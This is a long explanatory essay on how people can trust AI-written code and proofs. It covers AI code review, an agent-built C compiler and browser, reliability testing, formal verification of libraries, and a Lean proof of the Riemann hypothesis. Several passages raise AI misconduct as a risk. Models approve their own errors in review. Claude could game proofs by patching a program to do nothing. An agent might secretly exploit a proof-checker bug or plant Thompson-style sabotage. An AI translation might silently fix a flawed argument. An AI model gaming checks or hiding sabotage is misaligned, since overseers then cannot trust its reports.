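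Models differ greatly in how well they check their own work. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), ten models updated old code and introduced 262 errors that changed what the programs did. The models then each reviewed their own code and together approved 31.7% of these errors. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, while the other five missed between 20% and 100%. How often a model introduced errors didn't predict how many of them it missed in review, so an assessor would have to test each model as a reviewer.

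*Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a model reviewed work better in a new conversation, where it saw only the finished product, than in the conversation that had produced it. Switching to a different model may help too, but the benefit could shrink as models improve. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which the mistakes of larger and more accurate models were more alike.

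### Relying on a clean review

Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance a serious risk, because teams may treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. Trębacz said in the talk that people had already started to do this. In the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, Gergely describes hearing of developers who approve a change whenever the AI review has no real comments. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews led expert developers to find additional minor issues but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time.

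Anthropic runs a similar tool on nearly all of its own pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), the share that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher if engineers don't always spend the hour that Trębacz sometimes needed to judge a comment. The tool can't approve a pull request, so a person still has to decide, but this adds little protection if that person approves whatever the tool doesn't criticise.

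*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents should replace human inspection. An agent can consider the full file, its tests and its history together, try out a fix, and work with the same care at any hour. If AI reviewers find more faults than people do, replacing people could well improve the code. The assessor would still need evidence of how many faults the AI reviewers miss.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking whether people still understand the work they approve. Auditors would choose pieces of AI research and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. If a quarter of the work would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. No company has tried this yet, and understanding a program doesn't guarantee that someone will notice its faults.

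An assessor could also audit the AI reviewer by having people read a random sample of the pull requests it passed. If people never missed a fault, finding none in 300 pull requests would again support a failure rate below 1 in 100. The median pull request at He's company in April 2026 was 61 lines, so reading 300 of that size at 200 lines an hour would take about 92 hours. If people noticed only half of the faulty pull requests, the sample would have to double to 600, which would take about 183 hours to read. One person could do that in about five weeks, whether the company produced 10,000 pull requests or 10 million. But a larger sample would not help with faults that people have no chance of noticing.

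## Programs written by AI agents that no person has read

At most software companies, a person still approves each change before it goes into the program. In early 2026, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried letting agents add code without waiting for a person to read it. Anthropic had a team of agents build a C compiler, and Cursor had a much larger team of agents build a web browser. Assurance about the results therefore has to come from something other than that approval step.

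### A compiler and a browser

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, which translates code written in the language C into instructions that a processor can run. Each agent claimed a task by putting a file with the task's name in a shared folder, did the work, added it to the program and started again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge. Carlini set the goal and a few features of the design, and spent most of the effort on tests that the agents could use to check their progress.

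The agents that wrote the browser worked in a hierarchy. Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that "planners" created tasks, "workers" completed them without considering the rest of the project, and a "judge" decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor had also tried a quality-control agent, but dropped it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison on faults visible in the browser's window.

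| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines |
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds |
| Time | Two weeks | About a week |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not published |
| Test results | Passes 99% of most compiler test suites | Not published |
| Works on | The Linux kernel, for three types of processor | Google's homepage, mostly |
| Known faults | Fails on some projects; produces slow code | Garbled tab name; badly styled buttons; a huge stray plus icon |

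The compiler also relies on GCC, a long-established free compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The code for that stage has to fit into 32 kilobytes, and the agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

Lin mentions "trillions of tokens" but gives no price. The compiler's agents read and wrote about 2.1 billion tokens, at an average cost of roughly $9 per million. At that price, one trillion tokens would cost about $9 million, though Cursor used different models and may have paid much less.

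People can read the compiler's code. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, published a review of it and was generally impressed. At 200 lines an hour, reading all of it would take 500 hours. Paying an engineer $100 an hour to do this would cost $50,000, two and a half times what the agents cost. The browser would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Both programs therefore seem to present a volume gap, though the compiler's is quite small.

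### How well outsiders could test them

The compiler was unusually easy to test because other people had already written large test suites for C compilers, and Carlini could compare its output with GCC's. GCC became essential when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, because all 16 kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the new compiler's share of the files. If it failed, the agents could hand more files back to GCC until they had narrowed down the cause.

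Even then, some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents had to search for the pairs that failed. Pages of a long contract can interact in the same way, but with the files, a computer could run each combination and check whether the kernel started.

A browser is harder to compare with a reference, because two good browsers may draw the same page slightly differently. Conformance suites, which are collections of tests based on the web's published standards, settle many questions about what is correct, and Willison called them the "cheat code" for building a browser with AI. Lin published no score from such a suite. Anybody can spot a stray icon in a screenshot, but a screenshot can't show whether the browser stops one website from reading what a user types into another, as it must.

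Both developers were cautious about what passing tests proves. Carlini, whose former job was breaking into companies' products to find weaknesses, warned that people tend to think software is finished when it passes its tests, though it seldom is. Cursor's agents also spent three weeks rewriting part of the company's own product, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, but Lin said it still needed careful review.

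Tests are even weaker against sabotage. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that would handle almost every program normally, but would insert a secret password when it compiled one particular login program. Such a compiler could pass every standard test suite. There is no sign that Claude wrote anything like this, but a 99% pass rate does not rule it out.

### Nobody understood large programs before AI either

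The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and no one person has ever understood all of it, yet people run banks and hospitals on it. Its developers divide it into modules that interact through agreed interfaces, test the modules, and keep a public list of who is responsible for each one. An assessor who can't read the whole kernel can still ask whether every important part has a competent owner. This is a strong objection to the claim that a volume gap is as bad as a competence gap, because if it were, nobody could ever have had justified confidence in an operating system. Cursor's browser has about 1,000 files, and in principle its developers could organise it in the same way.

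The usual reply is that each part of a human-built system once had an author who understood it. The threedots.tech essay *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it* describes how people who write code by hand know its whole context and discover awkward cases along the way. A person reviewing an agent's code has to rebuild that context and may miss bugs that nobody would write by hand. The essay's example is a seemingly simple feature that came to 50,000 lines.

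Carlini's agents didn't keep this understanding either. Each session began with no memory of the earlier ones and had only the code and whatever notes previous agents had left. An assessor could ask a new agent why a line is there, but the agent would be interpreting the code afresh, not recalling why the line was written.

In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) reports hearing from more and more programmers who no longer know what is in their own codebase. Maintainers of open-source projects are also running out of time to learn what is in theirs. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting in February 2026. If 50 changes arrive each day and the maintainers can handle 40, the queue grows by ten a day, and changes that wait too long no longer fit the program. Another project, Pi, automatically closes proposals from anyone its maintainers don't already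 trust. Maintainers' time can run short even when someone else finds the faults. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic sent maintainers detailed reports of flaws that its models had found, and concluded that the maintainers' time had become a major bottleneck.

Ronacher argues that people have to understand what machines produce as long as machines can't be held responsible, but also describes how responsibility might move elsewhere. When weaving was mechanised, the factory became responsible for bad cloth instead of the weaver, and replaced it. A software company could likewise accept liability for code that none of its staff understand. Customers could then sue the company, but its acceptance of liability wouldn't give an assessor any evidence that the code is safe.

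The reply shouldn't rely too much on how well the old system worked, because some of the confidence people had in human-built software was evidently undeserved. Authors forget and change jobs, and even code with attentive owners can have many vulnerabilities. Techzine reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after testing it with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The same model reported 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and independent security firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 they checked.

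Engineers could also take ownership of the code after it is written, if somebody paid them to read it. Twenty engineers could each take 50,000 lines of Cursor's browser and read them in 250 hours, or about six weeks. They might never learn why an agent chose one design over another, but they could learn what the code does and take responsibility for it. threedots.tech suggests reducing the reading by separating the critical code from the code that only affects appearance, and reading only the critical code. Neither approach would help if the engineers couldn't understand the individual parts, so the objection holds against the strong form of the equivalence claim.

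### What failure-free testing can show

If nobody reads the program, the assessor has to treat it as a closed box, giving it inputs and observing the outputs. Statistics then limits how much the assessor can learn.

Suppose a program fails with probability p each time it runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, this is about 3/n, the rule of thumb for random samples, because (1 − 3/n)^n is close to e^−3, or 0.05. For a system that runs continuously, n is the number of hours tested without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test conditions match real use.

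Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in 10^9 hours of flight. Showing this by testing alone would take:

3 / 10^−9 = 3 × 10^9 hours ≈ 340,000 years

Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the time to 34 years. If the software failed once during the test, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 × 10^9 hours. If engineers fixed the fault, they would have a new program and, strictly speaking, would have to restart the test.

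Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that measuring software reliability at this level was infeasible. They also considered having several teams write the same program and putting the versions' outputs to a vote. If three versions each failed once in 1,000 hours and their failures were unrelated, all three would fail in the same hour only once in 10^9 hours. But showing that the failures are unrelated to that degree would also take an impossible amount of testing.

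Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what a long run without failures says about the future. If the assessor starts out with no idea of the failure rate, and the program then runs for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is roughly:

T / (T + t)

A program that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another year, and a 1 in 11 chance of working for another ten. Greater confidence requires other evidence, such as how people built the software. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence was usually strong enough.

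These formulas use only the amount of testing and the number of failures. A million lines of dull code would need three billion hours of testing, and so would 1,000 lines too ingenious for any expert to follow. The strong form of the equivalence claim is therefore correct for a program tested without reading its code. The two programs differ only if somebody reads them, because a patient reader could find further evidence in the dull code.

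For less demanding targets, testing works well regardless of how the program is written. Showing that a program fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing, which 100 machines can complete in under two weeks. However, the testers have to recognise a failure when it happens. A crash is easy to detect, but a payroll program that calculates the wrong tax may run smoothly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs like the payroll error rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for.

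With ordinary testing, a bug that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as much computing to find. Theorem's *Systematically generating tests that would have caught Anthropic's top‑K bug* presents a method for which the effort grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The method analyses the program's structure, so it isn't closed-box testing, but a computer does the analysis rather than a person.

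### Proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof, which took 20 person-years to write. Few companies would pay for 23 lines of expert proof per line of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this and argued that agents should prove their code correct instead of having people review it. Kleppmann would prefer AI-written code with such a proof to code written by hand.

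In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the project, which took a few weeks. People wrote these libraries, but the method would work equally well on code written by agents.

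The project avoided writing specifications by hand, because the libraries already had fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that feeds random data to a library and watches for crashes. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned each test into a theorem:

1. A compiler combines the library and its fuzz test into one program, with added checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes.
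2. Software combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux, and generates a precise statement that the test always passes.
3. Claude writes a proof of the statement in the formal language Rocq, and Rocq's proof checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the statement for the new version.

The last step gives Claude an obvious way to cheat, which is to make the program do nothing so that it never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every change.

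The finished theorems cover 239 fuzz tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they guarantee that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. Some fuzz tests also check other properties, such as whether compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, and the proofs cover those too.

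Claude's proofs total 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 450 years of full-time work to read them. The proof checker goes through every step, so nobody has to read them. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that only inputs of tens of megabytes would trigger. According to the Russian news site OpenNET, one of the bugs was a memory flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML.

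### What the proofs leave out

The comparison with seL4 is fair on cost, but Claude's proofs are mostly weaker. The seL4 team proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's theorems show only that a particular test never fails. In at least one case, also reported by OpenNET, Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

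The theorems also assume a simplified computer, with a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, running a program that does one thing at a time. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors. Eight days later, Leip (2026) presented a similar proof for an x86 program in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and said that x86 is notably harder to model.

The most important omission is that a fuzz test uses a library in only one way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream. Its fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The proof succeeds because a single read is always safe. But suppose a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then requests 40 more. Only 24 are left, but a bug makes the library return 40 anyway, including 16 bytes of memory that it should not have read. Reading in pieces is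 normal, so an ordinary user of this "verified" library could trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues then examined 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. On average, the fuzz tests called only 22.1% of the functions each library offers. The figure was 6.5% for cJSON, which reads a common data format. Even a fuzz test that calls every function may call them in only one order.

They propose replacing fuzz tests with "verification harnesses", programs that turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls. Their AI agents wrote harnesses that cover 89.3% of the functions on average, and ordinary testing with these harnesses revealed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorems, which will be harder because the proofs must cover sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

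### Who has to read the specification

A proof reduces how much people have to read but doesn't eliminate it. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, people still have to check that the fuzz tests and theorem statements express what users want, and that the models of the processor and Linux are accurate. They also have to trust the proof checker and the computer it runs on. Anthropic published some of the proofs and the components that people must trust, and invited others to check them.

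Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss a case where much less of this had happened. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude to describe a software package in a formal language, and a couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but argue that such an exercise doesn't yet show whether the code is correct, because a proof applies only to the formal description it starts from. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, similarly warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

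*PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people mainly review the specification. In the prototype, a team first agrees on a specification of what the software should do. An agent then writes the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, with ordinary tests where no proof is possible. People then read a short report of what was proved instead of every line of code.

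This works when the specification is short enough to read. Lim and colleagues could review their harnesses with little effort, but they left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic. Each has more than 2,000 functions, and a harness covering them all would be too large to review properly. The volume gap then applies to the specification instead of the code. A competence gap could apply there too, since a reader who doesn't understand encryption can't tell whether a specification for it leaves out something important.

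A formal proof could cover more of the agent-built compiler's job than of the agent-built browser's. A compiler has a fairly precise job: to produce instructions that do what the source code says. Researchers have already proved a C compiler called CompCert correct, and agents could try to do the same for Carlini's. For a browser, agents might prove that no web page can make it crash or corrupt its memory, which would be very valuable. But that proof wouldn't rule out display errors, such as a huge plus icon next to Google's search button.

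## The Riemann hypothesis proof and other proofs too long to read

Proof checkers can also settle questions in pure mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, was the field's most famous unsolved problem until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude and released it without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at 200 lines an hour would take one person about 44 years of full-time work.

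The Lean and Mathlib communities, who develop Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They hadn't read the 17 million lines either, but they had good grounds for their verdict, and the Riemann hypothesis is now proved.

### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ(s). When s is a number greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) except 1. The function is zero at every negative even number. According to the hypothesis, all the other zeros have a real part of 1/2. The zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Mathematicians have published thousands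 of results in which they assume the hypothesis is true.

The release also proves the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that volunteers who unpacked the release found 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Alpöge had guided Claude towards the main idea but admitted not having mastered large parts of the argument. Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

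### How a computer checks a proof that nobody can follow

Lean relies on a kernel, a small program that checks every inference. It works like this:

1. Lean translates the source code into a raw proof that leaves no step out. For the Riemann hypothesis, the raw proof fills about 62 gigabytes.
2. The kernel goes through the definitions and theorems in order. Each proof may use only Lean's axioms and whatever the kernel has already accepted.
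3. The kernel checks that each step follows a permitted rule and gives the claimed result.
4. If every step passes, the kernel accepts the theorem, and later proofs can use it. A single bad step is enough for a rejection.

Suppose the kernel has accepted the theorem that n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n. A later proof applies it to 7 and concludes that 7 × 8 is even. The kernel checks that 7 is a whole number and that putting 7 into the theorem gives exactly this conclusion. The check is the same whether the step is part of a school exercise or an argument that no mathematician can follow.

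A patient clerk with a copy of the rules could make the same check by hand. In effect, writing a proof in Lean turns a competence gap into a volume gap, because people who will never understand the argument can still judge any single step, and a computer can check them all. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged the checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One checker, con-leche, checked 1.47 million definitions and theorems in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, or about 7,500 a second. A checker that examines every step isn't vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which can defeat a judge who has time for only a sample of the steps.

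### Buzzard's four questions

A successful check proves less than people often assume. Eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explained why in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Buzzard proposed four questions for anyone who wants to rely on an AI-written proof in Lean. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

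1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

A formal statement can be wrong and still look right. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard gives the example of a short Lean version that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

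Nobody could have proved that statement, so a finished proof rules out mistakes of this kind, but a proved statement can still be weaker than people intended. For example, if a mistake in a definition meant that nothing counted as a zero of the zeta function, the Riemann hypothesis would be trivial to prove. Only a person who knows what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis can catch that mistake.

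For Alpöge's release, that person has about twenty lines to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. In words, the main definition is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Without the clause about negative even numbers, −2 would be a counterexample. The clause about 1 excludes a point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Every function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) an arbitrary one, about −0.977.

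David Loeffler first announced a formal statement without that last clause, which was added after Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out a problem at 1. If the arbitrary value there had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero in the wrong place, and the formal hypothesis would have been false. The value isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, but nobody had planned that.

Twenty lines are enough only because they build on a great deal of earlier work by other people. They use Mathlib's zeta function, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the definitions. Mathlib also contains proofs of known facts about the function, such as its zeros at the negative even numbers, and those proofs would probably have failed if the definition were badly wrong.

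Other formal statements take much longer to read. Buzzard describes one of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A proof makes it less likely that the statement is false, but a statement that is too weak could also be proved. Both gaps then apply to the definitions instead of the proof, as with the encryption libraries.

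Compiling the code takes computing power but no mathematical skill. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic used Claude to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean and asked Buzzard to look at the result. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, so he declined to make any claim about the code until Anthropic lent him a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). Dozens of people compiled it within a day and obtained the same raw proof.

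Code can also compile without proving what its author promised. An author could give a familiar name a new meaning somewhere in the 175,187 files, so that the last line looked like the Riemann hypothesis but amounted to 1 = 1. To rule this out, the Lean community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Sutherland also listed the axioms that the theorems depend on. Authors have to mark any gap in a Lean proof with a placeholder, which would appear in this list. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

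### Who checks the checker

The last of Buzzard's questions was a real concern in 2026. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a bug that lets the kernel accept one false statement could let an author prove the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Such bugs are called soundness bugs, and Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, published reports on them on 1 and 24 August 2026. De Moura (2026) explained in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents had become very good at finding them.

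Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that people had found very few such bugs until a short spike of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might secretly exploit a bug instead of writing a difficult proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, had never seen an agent try this unless asked to.

The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Five of them accepted the original proof of the Riemann hypothesis:

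| Checker | How it differs from the others | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Independently written, in the language Rust | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Follows the official kernel's design closely | Accepted, after a higher step limit for five files |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof that it is consistent | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
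| con-ron | A Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that the two match | Accepted |

Con-leche was only a few months old. On 30 July 2026, Breitner asked Claude for a checker that would justify each of its own steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. The resulting program was too slow to be practical, but work on it led to con-leche. Claude wrote con-leche and a proof of its consistency under Breitner's close supervision. Consistency here means that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets, so it can never accept a proof of a false statement.

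This guarantee holds only if set theory is free of contradictions. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The proof also doesn't cover the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-ron removes much of the risk from compiler bugs, since the same bug is unlikely to occur in both Lean's compiler and Rust's.

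The checking is also somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through. But a false Riemann proof would get through only if con-leche had a real fault, the Riemann proof triggered it, and nanoda and lean4lean both accepted the same false step.

Claude helped to find the proof, wrote con-leche, and ran many of the checks for Sutherland through Anthropic's coding tool. An assessor worried about correlated errors should therefore give little weight to Claude's agreement with itself. However, nanoda and lean4lean existed before con-leche, the checkers don't rely on Claude's opinion of the proof, and anyone can run them again on the published file. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers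 had unnoticed bugs at once. Those bugs would also have to let the same error through.

People can therefore accept the result without trusting Claude or Alpöge, but they do have to trust a twenty-line statement, the Mathlib definitions behind it, three axioms, and a few programs that mathematicians use for all their other Lean proofs.

The volume could still become a problem for the checkers. Con-leche needs about 50 gigabytes of memory to check the raw proof. De Moura mentions another Lean proof of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that the present way of running outside checkers won't scale that far, and proposes two engineering fixes, a more compact file format and a way to recheck only what has changed.

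### The same theorem at a two-hundredth of the length

On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, made with colleagues and Claude. The shorter of its two editions has about 76,000 lines of code, compared with roughly 15 million in the original, excluding comments and blank lines. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read it in under ten weeks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked this edition too. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six kernels, including the ordinary and hardened versions of Lean's own, accepted it after five hours.

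Shortening the original had been hard. Volunteers found that automatically removing unused code would save at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established mathematics that Mathlib lacked.

The volunteers did better, working by hand and with their own AI agents. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that they cut the original by about a fifth, to 13.7 million lines. They merged more than 6,000 changes in a week, at peaks of 460 an hour. A software company that did this with ordinary code would not know what it was shipping. With a proof, people can accept changes they haven't read, because the statement stays the same and the checkers will reject the proof if a change breaks it.

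An assessor who judged the proof's difficulty by its length on 20 and 25 November would have been badly wrong on one date or the other, because the mathematics didn't become 200 times easier in between. Sernau's other edition is longer, at about 300,000 lines of code, but easier for people to follow because it was written to be readable.

Alpöge's figures are even less reliable. He had said that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which was a reason not to publish it. Its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or smaller than 1/2. Three days later Alpöge admitted that the page count was a "joke" and that he had inflated the text on purpose, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The real length was about 60,000 pages. Jay, who may not have known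 this, used the 250,000-page figure to estimate that Sernau's short edition would come to just under 1,300 pages of prose. The same calculation with 60,000 pages gives about 310.

Formal proofs of known theorems can also be very long. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for three decades before Claude translated it into Lean. The translation came to 13 million lines, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. That is about 100,000 lines for each page of the original. Claude had to prove whatever Mathlib didn't already contain, including earlier results that Wiles could cite in a sentence.

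A proof far shorter than Alpöge's Lean code can still be hard to assure. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the same hypothesis without AI. By then another mathematician had already spent months on it. Vakil updated the post about eight hours later to say that readers had used AI models to find problems in the draft. Masullo wrote it for people to read, but an assessor who wants to rely on it has to follow the argument or trust somebody who has.

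### OpenAI's 722 papers

In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once. Buzzard counts 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, while Williams counts 706 significant results. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which came with Lean code.

Three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code have been retracted. That rate is low, but it reflects only the errors that somebody has found. An assessor of these papers is in much the same position as the tax office, except that an expert may need months to judge a single paper.

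The papers with Lean code vary too. Buzzard found that of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that impressive, but it is not the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and seems to have published whatever it had finished. Still, a reader who assumed that Lean code guaranteed the main theorem would be wrong about one time in eight.

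Buzzard had no reason to think the remaining proofs would fail his tests, but many had not yet been tested. Alpöge's 17 million lines ended in five closely related statements, which dozens of volunteers rushed to check. OpenAI's release contained hundreds of separate statements, and a person has to compare the formal version of each with the paper. If an expert took an hour over each of the 290, the job would take more than seven working weeks. The human work depends on the number and length of the statements, and hardly at all on the length of the proofs. The difference in assurance had little to do with how capable the two companies' models were.

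A Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof published with it is correct. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. They showed that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written one. An AI system that translates a flawed argument into Lean may fix the flaw without saying so, or prove the theorem another way. The theorem is then proved, but people who read the written argument may be studying a mistake. Alpöge's release had no written proof, so it avoided this problem.

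### Certain but not understood

Many mathematicians were still unhappy with AI-generated proofs. They hope to learn something from a proof, and Landymore reports their complaint that the AI companies' releases are too long and obscure to teach them much. This complaint applies fully to the Riemann proof. Terence Tao ranked three results announced on 20 November by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. Mathematicians also object to doing the grunt work of verifying results that the companies rush out. This objection applies to much of OpenAI's release, but less to the Riemann proof, which volunteers confirmed in about a day.

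Not understanding the proof does limit what people can be assured of. The checkers confirmed five theorems about the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend to a wider family of functions, but the certificate provides no evidence for that. An expert who understood the proof could say where the method is likely to stop working. But understanding the proof adds almost no assurance for someone who only needs the theorem, such as a mathematician whose paper assumed the Riemann hypothesis.

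Philosophers had a version of this argument in the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to more than 1,000 cases and had a computer work through them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that a mathematician must be able to survey a proof, meaning read it through and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant relying on something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, and that an argument can be a proof even if nobody can survey it.

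Tymoczko was right that confidence in a computer-assisted proof depends partly on machines working correctly. But human readers are fallible too, and an assessor can repeat a computer's check with much less effort than a referee's. The original four-colour proof also relied on a program written for that one problem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version that a general proof checker could verify, so people no longer had to trust the special program.

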